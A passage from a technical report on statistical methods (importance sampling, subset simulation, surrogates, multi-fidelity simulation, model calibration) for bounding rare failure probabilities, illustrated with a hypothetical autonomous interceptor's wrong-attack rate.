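$$\hat{p}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{f_m(z_i)}{h(z_i)}.$$

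Here *I<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a wrong attack and 0 otherwise, and *f<sub>m</sub>* is the density of the margin when its mean is *m*. Suppose *h* is a bell curve centred on zero, so that half the simulated encounters are wrong attacks. The weight is then exp(*mz* − *m*²/2), and about 450 runs estimate the failure probability at *m* = 4 to within 10%. Because *m* appears only in the weights, the same runs also cover every *m* from 3 to 4, whereas nested Monte Carlo took 160 million runs.

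With a poor choice of *h*, reweighting can take more runs than direct simulation. If testers took ordinary runs at *m* = 4 and reweighted them to *m* = 3, they would need about 3.4 million, compared with 74,000 for simulating *m* = 3 directly. Few runs at *m* = 4 fail, and the whole estimate would depend on those few. To fix this, Troffaes finds the worst value, moves *h* there, runs again and repeats. The process can stop when the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as precise, is close to the actual number of runs.

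Importance sampling looks better in the interceptor example than it would on a real weapon. Reweighting can account for unknowns that change how likely the inputs are, such as how often haze occurs, but not for unknowns that change what happens in a run. For example, if nobody knows whether the software mistakes an air ambulance for a drone, reweighting can't change a simulated run in which the weapon held off into one in which it wrongly attacked. In a real weapon, *m* would partly be an unknown of the second kind, because the margin is an output of the software.

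Non-intrusive imprecise simulation can handle both kinds of unknown, provided that testers can set them as inputs to the simulator. Song, Wei and colleagues, in *Generalization of non-intrusive imprecise stochastic simulation for mixed uncertain variables*, draw the unknowns at random together with everything else, make one set of runs, and work out afterward how the failure probability depends on each unknown. For an unknown constant *y* they use Bayes' rule:

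$$P(\text{fail}\mid y)=\frac{P(\text{fail})\,f(y\mid \text{fail})}{f(y)}.$$

The distribution *f*(*y*) only spreads the runs over the range, so using it doesn't involve the claims about belief that interval advocates object to. When there are many unknowns, Song and colleagues write the failure probability as an average plus an effect for each unknown and each pair of unknowns, and drop the effects of larger combinations. They check the random error by resampling the runs. They also measure the dropped effects' share of the variance and suggest 3% as an acceptable maximum.

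That check can miss an error at the worst corner because it averages over the whole range. In the interceptor with ten unknowns, the single and pair effects account for more than 99% of the variance, which is easily enough to pass the check. But at the corner where all ten unknowns are at their worst, those effects add up to 11.2 in 10,000 instead of 13.5. Testers should simulate the predicted worst case directly before they rely on it.

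In *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2025) also assign an artificial distribution to the unknowns and recover the result for each value afterward. Their method used 2,000 samples, a thousandth of the roughly 2 million in the double loop they compared it with, which had 201 outer points and 10,000 inner samples at each. However, they were estimating the whole distribution of a structure's response. For a rare failure, even the double loop would have too few inner samples, since 10,000 encounters at *m* = 4 produce on average a third of one wrong attack.

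### Approaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. At *m* = 4, one encounter in ten has a margin below 2.72. Starting from those encounters, the tester generates new ones that also stay below 2.72, and one in ten of these falls below 1.67. The next two levels are 0.91 and 0.28. Of the encounters below 0.28, about 32% are below zero and so are wrong attacks. Multiplying the stages gives

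$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.32 = 3.2\times10^{-5}.$$

With 1,000 runs per stage, the method takes about 5,000 runs in total. It requires a graded measure of how close each run came to failure, because a simulator that outputs only "attacked" or "held off" gives the tester no intermediate levels.

In *Estimation of the lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure*, Alvarez, Uribe and Hurtado (2018) combine subset simulation with random sets, where each sample is a box of possible input values instead of a single point. They draw each box by taking a horizontal slice through each input's p-box, then use an optimiser to find the best and worst outcomes within the box. The share of boxes whose worst outcome is a failure estimates the upper failure probability, and the share in which even the best outcome is a failure estimates the lower one.

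They tested this on a six-bar steel truss whose failure interval is close to the interceptor's. Plain Monte Carlo used 10 million boxes for the lower end and 100,000 for the upper, and gave an interval of 2.6 in 100,000 to 1.67 in 1,000. Subset simulation gave nearly the same interval with 5,000 and 3,000 boxes, but each box took 200 to 250 evaluations of the truss model, or about 1.8 million in total. The figures are averages over 50 repetitions, and the lower end varied by about 33% from one repetition to the next. Reducing this variation to 10% in a single calculation would take roughly eleven times as many boxes.

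Random sets also discard known information about a distribution's shape, because they treat every p-box as distribution-free, allowing any distribution within its bounds. In a two-variable example, Alvarez and colleagues got a failure probability between 0.00026 and 0.503. A method that kept the normal shape gave 0.009 to 0.431, and its lower bound was about 35 times higher. The wider interval is valid, but part of its width comes from the method, so no test of the weapon would remove that part.

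In line sampling, the tester converts the random inputs to standard normal variables and finds a direction in the input space that leads toward failure. The tester then draws parallel lines in that direction from random starting points and finds where each line crosses into failure. If a line crosses once, at distance *d*, the chance of failure along it is Φ(−*d*). The average of these chances over the lines estimates the failure probability. If the interceptor's only random input were one normally distributed noise term, a single line would give the exact probability.

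De Angelis and colleagues used line sampling on a model of a remotely piloted research aircraft that NASA had released without its source code. They made 1,000 preliminary samples to find the direction of the lines, then used 100 lines and 500 boxes. The computed probability that an output exceeded 0.39 was between 0.038 and 0.44. As they raised the threshold and the event became rarer, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower grew from 14 at 0.4 to about 8,600 at 0.8 (3.3 in 10,000 against 3.8 in 100 million).

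Uncertainty for Engineers warns that line sampling is ineffective when the boundary between safety and failure is highly non-linear. This is a serious limitation for image recognition, where failures may occur in many small, scattered regions that do not all lie in one direction.

Some methods need fewer simulations even when no one knows where failures lie. Zhang and Beer, in *Interval quasi-Monte Carlo method for reliability assessment with imprecise probability*, replaced random points with evenly spread ones, which leave fewer gaps. On a loaded steel frame, about 3,000 such points gave nearly the same interval as 100,000 random ones. But the frame fails in 1 to 3 cases in 100. The interceptor's wrong attacks are much rarer, so 3,000 points of any kind would contain few or none of them.

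| Problem and source | Method | Samples | Failure interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-bar truss (Alvarez and colleagues) | Monte Carlo with boxes | 10 million (lower end), 100,000 (upper end) | 0.000026 to 0.00167 |
| Six-bar truss (Alvarez and colleagues) | Subset simulation with boxes | 5,000 (lower end), 3,000 (upper end) | 0.000025 to 0.00161 |
| Steel frame (Zhang and Beer) | Monte Carlo with boxes | 100,000 | 0.0118 to 0.0287 |
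| Steel frame (Zhang and Beer) | Evenly spread boxes | 3,001 | 0.0113 to 0.0287 |
| Research aircraft (De Angelis and colleagues) | Line sampling with boxes | 500, after 1,000 preliminary samples | 0.038 to 0.44 |

The choice of method hardly affects the interval for the truss and the frame, but the description of the inputs can affect an interval far more. Zhang and Beer also studied a truss under wind load, using 30 years of wind records. When they assumed a particular family of distributions and an interval for its mean, the failure probability was between 0.012 and 0.027. When they used only the mean and standard deviation of the records, it was between 0 and 0.37.

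The input ranges can also be wrong. After Li and colleagues calculated their maximum of 22 in 100 for the foundation, they updated a separate Bayesian model with five published measurements of each soil property. The 95% range for the failure probability became 11 to 55 in 100. All five measured soil weights were below the interval that the earlier calculation had allowed for the mean. Even a perfect optimiser would not have corrected this error, because it would have searched the same wrong interval.

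### Guaranteed bounds and black boxes

Sampling and optimisation give estimates, but some methods can prove that the failure probability lies within certain bounds. Crespo and colleagues do this for systems whose safety requirements are polynomials, which they rewrite in a form called the Bernstein expansion. Suppose a system fails when its safety margin is negative, and the margin is 1 − 3*u* + 3*u*² for an input *u* between 0 and 1. The Bernstein coefficients are 1, −0.5 and 1. The margin always lies between the smallest and largest of these coefficients, so it is at least −0.5. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the system can fail.

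Cutting the range in half then gives coefficients of 1, 0.25 and 0.25 on the left and 0.25, 0.25 and 1 on the right. All are positive, so the margin is positive everywhere and no failure is possible. Sampling a finite number of points could not prove this without further assumptions about the function.

With several inputs, the algorithm cuts the input space into boxes, labels each one safe, failing or undecided, and keeps splitting the undecided ones. The failure probability is guaranteed to be at least the total probability of the failing boxes and at most 1 minus the total probability of the safe boxes. In one example with two random inputs, the bounds were 0.492 and 0.571, and further splitting would have narrowed them. When some inputs are unknown constants, the same approach encloses the whole range of possible failure probabilities and the values of the constants that produce the lowest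 and highest.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *Bounding the Failure Probability Range of Polynomial Systems Subject to P-box Uncertainties*, Crespo, Kenny and Giesy obtained tight bounds with more than 4,000 boxes in a problem with two inputs. An infrared image of 640 by 512 pixels has 327,680 inputs. For free p-boxes, they also had to search for the worst curve between the bounds. They found that a guaranteed search required too much computation for problems of even moderate size, so they used an ordinary optimiser, which can miss the worst curve.

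Guaranteed methods also need access to the source code. De Angelis and colleagues explain that rigorous bounds require breaking the code into elementary operations and following an interval through each one. Testers of a black box can only choose inputs and observe outputs, and the software could behave differently between any two inputs they try. A supplier may keep the code secret, or the code may be lost. De Angelis and colleagues also count deep learning models as black boxes because of their complexity.

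A neural network is an explicit formula, so testers who have its weights could pass intervals through it. But the same inputs reappear throughout the network, so interval arithmetic would overstate the range, as it did in the Sandia workshop's small problem, and the bounds may become too wide to be useful. Testers would also need bounds for the program that generates the images and the code that tracks the target. Without these bounds, the highest failure probability they find is only an estimate for the conditions they searched, and the true maximum may be higher. They can search more conditions by replacing the simulator with a surrogate model, a faster approximation fitted to some of its runs, but this adds approximation error.

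## Can cheaper simulators and surrogate models be trusted with rare failures?

A surrogate can be accurate about a typical encounter and badly wrong about how often failures occur. Suppose the testers replace the interceptor's simulator with a surrogate that overstates the recognition margin by 0.2 in every encounter. At *m* = 3, its average margin of 3.2 is only 7% too high, but it puts the failure probability at 6.9 in 10,000, about half the simulator's 13.5. If it understates the margin by 0.2 instead, the failure probability nearly doubles, as it did when the testers lowered their minimum for *m* to 2.8. A constant error of δ multiplies or divides the failure probability by roughly *e*<sup>*m*δ</sup>, so the same error changes it by a larger factor at *m* = 4, where failures are rarer.

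Common measures of fit can hide this. The surrogate above has an *R*² of 0.96, meaning its mean squared error is only 4% of the margin's variance. A surrogate whose errors scatter independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same *R*² but raises the failure probability by only a fifth, so testers can't tell the two apart from *R*² alone.

An error of 0.2 in the predicted margin is harmless when the margin is 2, because the interceptor holds off either way. It matters only when the margin is close to zero. Testers should therefore concentrate their high-fidelity runs near the failure boundary, the conditions in which the margin is zero.

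### Locating the failure boundary

Kriging, also called Gaussian process regression, is a common way to do this. A Kriging surrogate reproduces every simulator run used to fit it. For any other input it gives a predicted margin μ and a standard deviation σ, which is usually larger far from the existing runs. The testers then proceed as follows:

1. Run the simulator at about a dozen well-spread inputs and fit the surrogate.
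2. Draw a large sample of inputs, perhaps a million, and predict the margin for each.
3. Count the predicted failures. Count them again with every prediction lowered by 2σ, and once more with every prediction raised by 2σ. Stop if the last two counts differ by no more than 5% of the original count.
4. Otherwise, find the input with the largest Φ(−|μ|/σ), which is the chance that the surrogate has the wrong sign. Run the simulator there, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

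Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, extend this procedure to intervals of failure probability. For a parametric p-box, they fit a second surrogate that predicts the failure probability from the unknown parameters. They choose the next parameter values to try by balancing values with promising predictions against values with very uncertain ones. They can reuse simulator runs across parameter values because the parameters affect only how likely each input is. For a free p-box, they use random sets and search each box of input values for its lowest and highest margins, with the first surrogate in place of the simulator. They then fit further surrogates to those extremes.

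The method was tested on a simple two-variable formula, a vibrating mass on springs with six uncertain inputs, and a truss under seven uncertain loads.

| Problem and type of p-box | Simulator runs | Reference interval | Estimated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, parametric | about 15 | 0.000157 to 0.0114 | 0.000158 to 0.0114 |
| Formula, free | about 15 | 0.000078 to 0.0127 | 0.000076 to 0.0125 |
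| Oscillator, parametric | 197 for each end | 0.00242 to 0.00904 | 0.00241 to 0.00904 |
| Oscillator, free | 132 | 0.00071 to 0.0163 | 0.00067 to 0.0161 |
| Truss, parametric | 142 (lower end), 141 (upper end) | 0.000249 to 0.0762 | 0.000264 to 0.0762 |
| Truss, free | 118 | 0.000221 to 0.0922 | 0.000236 to 0.0916 |

The largest error is about 7%, at the lower end for the truss, and chance alone could easily produce an error that large with a million samples of a perfect surrogate. An earlier analysis of the same truss used random samples in the outer loop and estimated the upper end at 0.0237, less than a third of the reference value. On these problems, the surrogate caused much less error than a poor search of the unknown parameters.

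These are smooth problems with two to seven inputs, whereas the interceptor's camera image has hundreds of thousands. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tests a neural network that finds runways in camera images, but it describes each synthetic image by a few parameters of the approach, such as the glide angle and the distance to the runway. An interceptor surrogate could likewise take angle, distance and haze as inputs. Camera noise would then make the simulator give different margins for the same inputs, and a surrogate that reproduces every run exactly would treat that noise as an effect of the inputs.

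### Failures the surrogate never finds

The stopping rule in step 3 relies on σ, which the surrogate itself supplies. If the early runs all show large margins, the surrogate may predict safety with a small σ across a small region of failures, and the procedure will stop without testing it. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) warns that too few or badly placed initial runs can bias the estimate. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) used a test function with six separate failure regions and a total failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Surrogates fitted to evenly spread runs often missed some of the regions. Adaptively chosen runs found most, but not all, of the failure points.

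The same problem appears in tests of automated driving. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of searching for failures. In an emergency-braking scenario, a surrogate-guided search found 164 failures per run on average, and a search with the full simulator alone found 76. But the surrogate-guided search covered only 11% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 60% for the full simulator. In a scenario where another car cut in, the figures were 17% and 83%. An estimate of the failure probability that leaves out whole groups of failures will be too low, however many examples it includes from the other groups.

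### Correcting a cheap simulator with an expensive one

Multi-fidelity methods combine many runs of a cheap simulator with a few runs of an expensive one. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, review the main types. The control variate method uses the cheap simulator to reduce the random error in the expensive one's failure count:

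$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0} I_{\text{exp}}(x_i)+\beta\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1} I_{\text{cheap}}(x_i)-\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0} I_{\text{cheap}}(x_i)\right].$$

Each *I* is 1 if that simulator produces a failure on input *x<sub>i</sub>* and 0 otherwise, *N*₁ is much larger than *N*₀, and β is a chosen weight. The bracket is zero on average, so an inaccurate fast simulator can't bias the result. But it can make the method useless, because the method saves runs only if the two simulators tend to fail on the same inputs.

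Two simulators can agree on almost every encounter yet have no failures in common. If two interceptor simulators each produced 1.35 wrong attacks per 1,000 encounters, but never in the same encounter, they would still agree 99.7% of the time. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 driving scenarios in both cheaper and more expensive simulators, which agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. The cheaper simulators caught only 25% of the failures that the expensive ones found for the first system, and 11% for the second. (The paper's footnote attaches these two percentages to the opposite systems, but only this pairing fits the agreement rates.) These figures imply correlations of about 0.05 and −0.14 between the simulators' failure verdicts. By Chaudhuri and Willcox's formula, testers would do better to spend the whole budget on the expensive simulator. The scenarios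 came partly from a search for failures, so the correlations could be different in ordinary traffic.

Multifidelity importance sampling uses the cheap simulator only to decide where to run the expensive one. Testers run the cheap simulator many times, collect the inputs that cause failures, and fit a distribution *h* to them. They then apply ordinary importance sampling to the expensive simulator, drawing its inputs from *h*:

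$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_{\text{exp}}(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{h(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim h,$$

where *f* is the real distribution of the inputs. Averaging over all possible draws from *h* gives

$$E[\hat p]=\int_{h>0} I_{\text{exp}}(x)\,f(x)\,dx = p-P(\text{failure where } h=0).$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased with respect to the expensive simulator only if *h* gives every failure region some chance of being sampled. Suppose that at *m* = 3 the expensive simulator produces 4 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters because of awkward viewing angles and another 9.5 because of sun glare. If the cheap simulator doesn't model glare and *h* is zero for the glare failures, the estimate will converge to 4 in 10,000. The interceptor will then appear to meet the limit of 5, and more runs will make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

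In Sorokin and colleagues' cut-in scenario, the less compute-intensive simulator found no failures that the more compute-intensive one confirmed, in six searches of about 600 tests each. The more compute-intensive simulator on its own found about 129 failures per search.

The usual protection is to draw some inputs from the real distribution. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) does this with a set probability at each draw. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which uses a model of human driving to predict where an automated car will crash, includes an exploration term for the same reason. This makes the estimate unbiased, but the estimate from a small study can still be far off. If the interceptor's testers make 2,000 expensive runs and draw 10% of them from the real distribution,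 they have an 83% chance of seeing no glare failure at all. They would then report about 4 failures in 10,000. If they saw one glare failure, its large weight would raise the estimate to about 54 in 10,000. Many such studies would average to the correct 13.5 in 10,000, but the testers will do only one. They would need about 3,200 draws from the real distribution for a 95% chance of seeing at least one glare failure.

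### Adding surrogate error to the failure interval

The surrogate's error at a given input is fixed, and one simulator run would reveal it, so uncertainty about it is epistemic and belongs in the failure interval. If the testers can show that the interceptor's surrogate is never off by more than 0.2, the interval widens to between 1.3 in 100,000 and 2.56 in 1,000. Its upper end is then about 190 times its lower end, up from 43 times.

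To get such a bound, Sadeghi (2020), in *Uncertainty Modelling for Scarce and Imprecise Data in Engineering Applications*, proposes interval predictor models. These predict a lower and an upper margin for each input instead of a single value. The band comes with a statistical guarantee that it contains the simulator's output for all but a small share ε of inputs. It follows that

$$P(\text{upper margin}<0)-\varepsilon\;\le\; p\;\le\; P(\text{lower margin}<0)+\varepsilon .$$

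For a simple beam, one of Sadeghi's models covers about 98% of inputs with 99.9% confidence. The same 2% gap in a model of the interceptor would add 200 in 10,000, or 40 times the limit, to the interceptor's upper bound. Reducing the uncovered share, ε, to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take at least 69,000 simulator runs, even for a band with only one adjustable parameter. Direct simulation at *m* = 3 takes 74,000 runs, so for a failure this rare, the surrogate's guarantee requires nearly as many runs as direct simulation.

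Some approximations are conservative. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Schöbi and Sudret, 2016) describes a version of the random-set method that cuts each p-box into thick slices and tries every combination of them instead of a random sample. Thick slices make the resulting range too wide, never too narrow, provided the optimiser finds the true extremes. However, with 20 slices for each of seven inputs, the method needs 2.56 billion optimisations.

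An expensive simulator also has numerical error if testers stop it early to save time. Probabilistic numerical models represent this error as a distribution over what the full calculation would have given. An earlier subset simulation method used these models but treated errors from the same model as independent. Nikolov and Hristov, in *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability* (2026), replace that assumption with Fréchet bounds, which gives a p-box for the failure probability.

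Nikolov and Hristov tested their method on a standard function whose failure probability is about 0.0066. The p-box generally narrowed as the computing budget grew. At one fairly high budget, they repeated the analysis 100 times, and the 95% interval contained the reference value in 51 of those runs, compared with fewer than 10 for the earlier method. That is a clear improvement, but a 95% interval that contains the reference value only about half the time is not reliable. They suspect the cause is the random sampling that their method inherited from the earlier one. If they are right, the p-box accounts for the simulator's numerical error but not fully for the random variation from sampling.

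### Results from driving, flight and air combat

Recent studies of vehicles mostly measure how quickly a method finds failures, and few estimate how often failures would occur. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator would agree, and used the high-fidelity one only when the classifier predicted disagreement. Their method found 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity simulator alone, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs. When they reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the high-fidelity one for one driving system and 16% for the other. Missing these failures may be acceptable in a search for bugs, but a failure rate that counted those tests as passes would be far too low.

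Drone testers face the same trade-off. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, screened tests in a simulator about ten times faster than the full one and checked only the predicted failures in the full simulator. Their method won two drone-testing competitions, but it cannot give a failure rate because it never checks the predicted passes. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reuses a surrogate across missions with the same geometry, but cautions that a drone may behave differently from one such mission to another. For instance, an interceptor facing north and one facing south see the sun in different places. At NASA and Sandia, Warner, Bomarito and Geraci (2025), in *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation*, tuned low-fidelity models of a spacecraft's descent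 and landing, but measured the variance of the resulting estimates, not failure rates.

The closest military example is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop AI pilots for air combat beyond visual range. One of its two technical aims, according to DARPA's *AIR* page, is to build fast and accurate models that "capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data." Morris reports in *DARPA, Lockheed team up for AI-enabled weapons, drones* that Lockheed Martin received $4.6 million to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons over 18 months.

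The published accuracy measurements are for predicting who wins an engagement. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained models to predict the outcome of simulated two-against-two engagements between AIR's agents. The best model was right 91.7% of the time and had an *R*² of 0.712. That may be accurate enough for studying tactics, but the model's error rate is about 60 times the interceptor's highest failure probability.

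DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16, but gave no failure rates. The programme's manager told Aerospace America that agents in earlier flights had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations instead of live sensors. The new aircraft will expose the agents to real sensors, which may reveal errors that comparing simulators could not.

With unlimited runs, a multi-fidelity estimate approaches the high-fidelity simulator's failure probability, which may differ from the real one. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of the random variation in driving. Simulations with a normal distribution produced significantly fewer crashes than real traffic, while those with a heavier-tailed distribution produced crashes at a rate consistent with the real one. A surrogate fitted perfectly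 to the simulation with the normal distribution would have reproduced its error. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) deals with such errors by adjusting its simulated traffic until the types of crash match real accident statistics. The interceptor's testers have no comparable record of wrong attacks.

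## How does the simulator's own error enter the bounds?

Suppose the interceptor's simulator gives an average recognition margin of 3.5 over desert, while the real weapon averages 3.2. The difference could have several causes. The testers may have entered too high a value for the camera's sensitivity, which is a parameter error. The simulator may use time steps that are too long, which is a numerical error. Or its equations may leave out something that no parameter value can restore, such as heat shimmer above the sand. This is a model-form error, and uncertainty about its size is model-form uncertainty.

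Testers can estimate numerical error without live trials. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, demonstrate this on a simulated wind tunnel in which the air must stay above 80 kelvin, because colder air may condense. They divided the tunnel into 128, 256 and then 512 cells and got temperatures of 85.31, 85.82 and 85.95 kelvin. The second change was about a quarter of the first, so the temperatures were converging on about 86.00 kelvin, and the coarsest grid was about 0.69 kelvin too cold. Roy and Oberkampf increased this error by a quarter for safety and used an interval extending 0.86 kelvin on either side of the prediction. They reject a probability distribution here because numerical error doesn't vary at random, so a second run on the same grid would have the same error.

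Model-form error is harder to estimate because only real data can reveal it. In limited testing of their method, Roy and Oberkampf found that it was a dominant part of the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate simulators.

### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed what became the standard way to allow for model-form error while fitting a simulator's parameters to real data. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes the equation as

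$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the result observed in the *i*-th real test, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the set of conditions the testers can control or measure, such as distance and haze. The simulator's output in those conditions is η, and θ stands for the best values of its unknown parameters. The discrepancy term δ is the difference between reality and the simulator when the simulator has those best values. It can be large in some conditions and small in others. Finally, ε is the noise in the observation. (The original version also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown constant.)

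The noise is aleatory, while θ and δ are fixed but unknown, so uncertainty about them is epistemic. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent δ by a Gaussian process, the same tool that Kriging surrogates use, and usually centre it on zero. Bayes' rule then gives a joint distribution for the parameters and the discrepancy. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) warns that if analysts leave δ out, fitting will adjust the parameters to compensate for a wrong model, which often biases the estimates.

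### Why the data cannot separate the two

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, study the problem on an imaginary machine that turns effort *x* into work. The simulator calculates work as β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. But the machine loses some work to friction, so it produces 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). At low effort the loss is tiny, but at *x* = 4 the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6.

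O'Hagan gives the efficiency that an analyst would estimate by fitting the simulator without a discrepancy term:

| Range of effort tested | 11 tests | 31 tests | 91 tests | Unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 | 0.656 | 0.611 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate. With 91 tests between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the true value is about 17 standard deviations away.

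Adding a discrepancy term makes the analyst less certain, but the estimate is still wrong. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, quote average estimates of 0.535 from 31 tests and 0.533 from 61. The error persists because any value of the efficiency β fits the data perfectly when paired with the right discrepancy. At *x* = 4, an efficiency of 0.65 needs a discrepancy of −0.43, and an efficiency of 0.55 needs one of only −0.03. In both cases the simulator's output and the discrepancy sum to 2.17. The data can't distinguish between the two, so the estimate depends on the prior distribution, and a prior centred on zero favours the smaller discrepancy and therefore the wrong efficiency.

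The remedy is to include accurate information about the discrepancy in the analysis. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero, with zero slope, at zero effort and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as friction would suggest. The estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. Li and Xiong use weaker information, the average discrepancy over some range of conditions. They get 0.574 by assuming that the average is zero over the whole range, and 0.629 by assuming that it is zero only over efforts up to 1, where friction matters little. Setting the average to its correct value recovers 0.650 exactly, but an analyst who already knew that value would have little need for the method.

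Their falling-ball example is closer to a weapon's flight. The simulator ignores air resistance, and the analyst has to estimate gravity, whose true value in the example is 10. The value that fits best over one second of fall is 7.41. If the analyst instead assumes the simulator is right on average over the first half-second, before drag builds up, the estimate is 8.94.

The same ambiguity can leave it unclear whether the interceptor meets its limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000 encounters. Suppose the simulator gives a margin of 3.5 over both desert and sea, but the live trials over desert average 3.2. Two explanations fit those trials equally well. If the camera's sensitivity is wrong, the real margin over the sea is also 3.2, and the failure probability there is 6.9 in 10,000, which is above the limit. If heat shimmer is the cause, the margin over the sea is still 3.5, and the failure probability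 is 2.3 in 10,000, which is below it.

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* suggests measuring several outputs, or testing in several operating conditions, to tell such explanations apart. The interceptor's testers could record the target's brightness and sharpness in each image as well as the margin. A wrong sensitivity would change the brightness of everything in view, whereas shimmer would mainly blur the edges.

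Testers can ignore the ambiguity if they need predictions only for conditions like those they have tested, because the sum of simulator and discrepancy is well determined there. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. In O'Hagan's example, the prediction at *x* = 1.5 is good and improves with more data.

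### Measuring the disagreement

Roy and Oberkampf prefer to measure the disagreement between the simulator and new data and add it to the p-box, leaving the simulator's parameters unchanged. They object to adjusting the parameters as soon as a disagreement appears, because that hides it from the decision-maker.

The testers measure the conditions of each live trial and run the simulator for those conditions. This gives a cumulative curve *F* for the simulated margins. The *n* live trials give a second curve *S<sub>n</sub>*, a staircase that rises by 1/*n* at each observed margin. The area validation metric is the area between the two:

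$$d=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F(z)-S_n(z)\right|dz.$$

The area *d* has the same units as the margin. Suppose four simulated encounters give margins of 2.5, 3.1, 3.7 and 4.3, and four live ones give 2.1, 2.9, 3.4 and 4.0. Because there are as many simulated encounters as live ones, the area is the average gap between the sorted values, so *d* = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.3. The testers then move each edge of the p-box outward by 0.3. The interceptor's mean margin now ranges from 2.7 to 4.3, and the upper end of its failure interval rises from 1.35 to 3.5 in 1,000.

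The box widens in both directions even though every live margin was lower than its simulated counterpart. A Kennedy-O'Hagan analysis would use that information to shift the prediction down.

The area also depends on the number of live trials. Even if the interceptor's simulator were perfect, 30 live trials would produce an area of about 0.23 on average, because a distribution with 30 steps never matches a smooth curve. Roy and Oberkampf point out that random measurement error in the trials also adds to the area, and the method counts this as simulator error.

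Those effects make the interval too wide, but a rare failure can make it far too narrow. Suppose *m* is 3, the simulator omits sun glare, and glare lowers the margin by 5 in one encounter in 100. With very many live trials, the area between the curves would settle at 0.05, because it averages the error over all encounters. Widening the box by 0.05 gives an upper end of 1.6 in 1,000, but the true failure probability is about 11 in 1,000. With 30 live trials, the testers would have a 74% chance of seeing no glare. The area would then average about 0.23, purely because the sample is small, and the upper end would be about 2.8 in 1,000, which is still far too low. The area is a reasonable measure of error in the middle of a distribution, but it doesn't bound the error in the tail, where the interceptor's wrong attacks are.

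### Extrapolating the area

The wind tunnel was meant to run at a pressure of 20 megapascals, but Roy and Oberkampf supposed that experiments were available only at 7, 10 and 12. They made up the experimental data to illustrate the method. The areas were 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 kelvin. They fitted a straight line to these three values and read off 2.30 at a pressure of 20. Then they added the half-width of a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new measurement should fall if the line is right:

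$$d_{\text{new}}=\max(\hat d,0)+P=2.30+0.97=3.27\ \text{kelvin}.$$

They widened the p-box by this amount on each side and by another 0.86 kelvin for numerical error. The single best simulation had predicted an air temperature of 85.3 kelvin, above the limit of 80. The full analysis gave a probability between 0 and 0.25 that the air would be too cold, so they advised heating it more.

Three points are very few for this calculation. They were close to a straight line, so the prediction interval was narrow, but this could easily be luck. If the middle area had been 2.80 kelvin instead of 2.89, the same formulas would have given 6.1 kelvin instead of 3.27.

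A trend line also can't account for physics that appears only outside the tested range. The air along the tunnel wall flows smoothly at the three test pressures but may be turbulent at 20 megapascals. Roy and Oberkampf allow for this by varying the tunnel's effective radius, but if their equations model turbulence badly in some other way, no experiment in smooth flow will show it.

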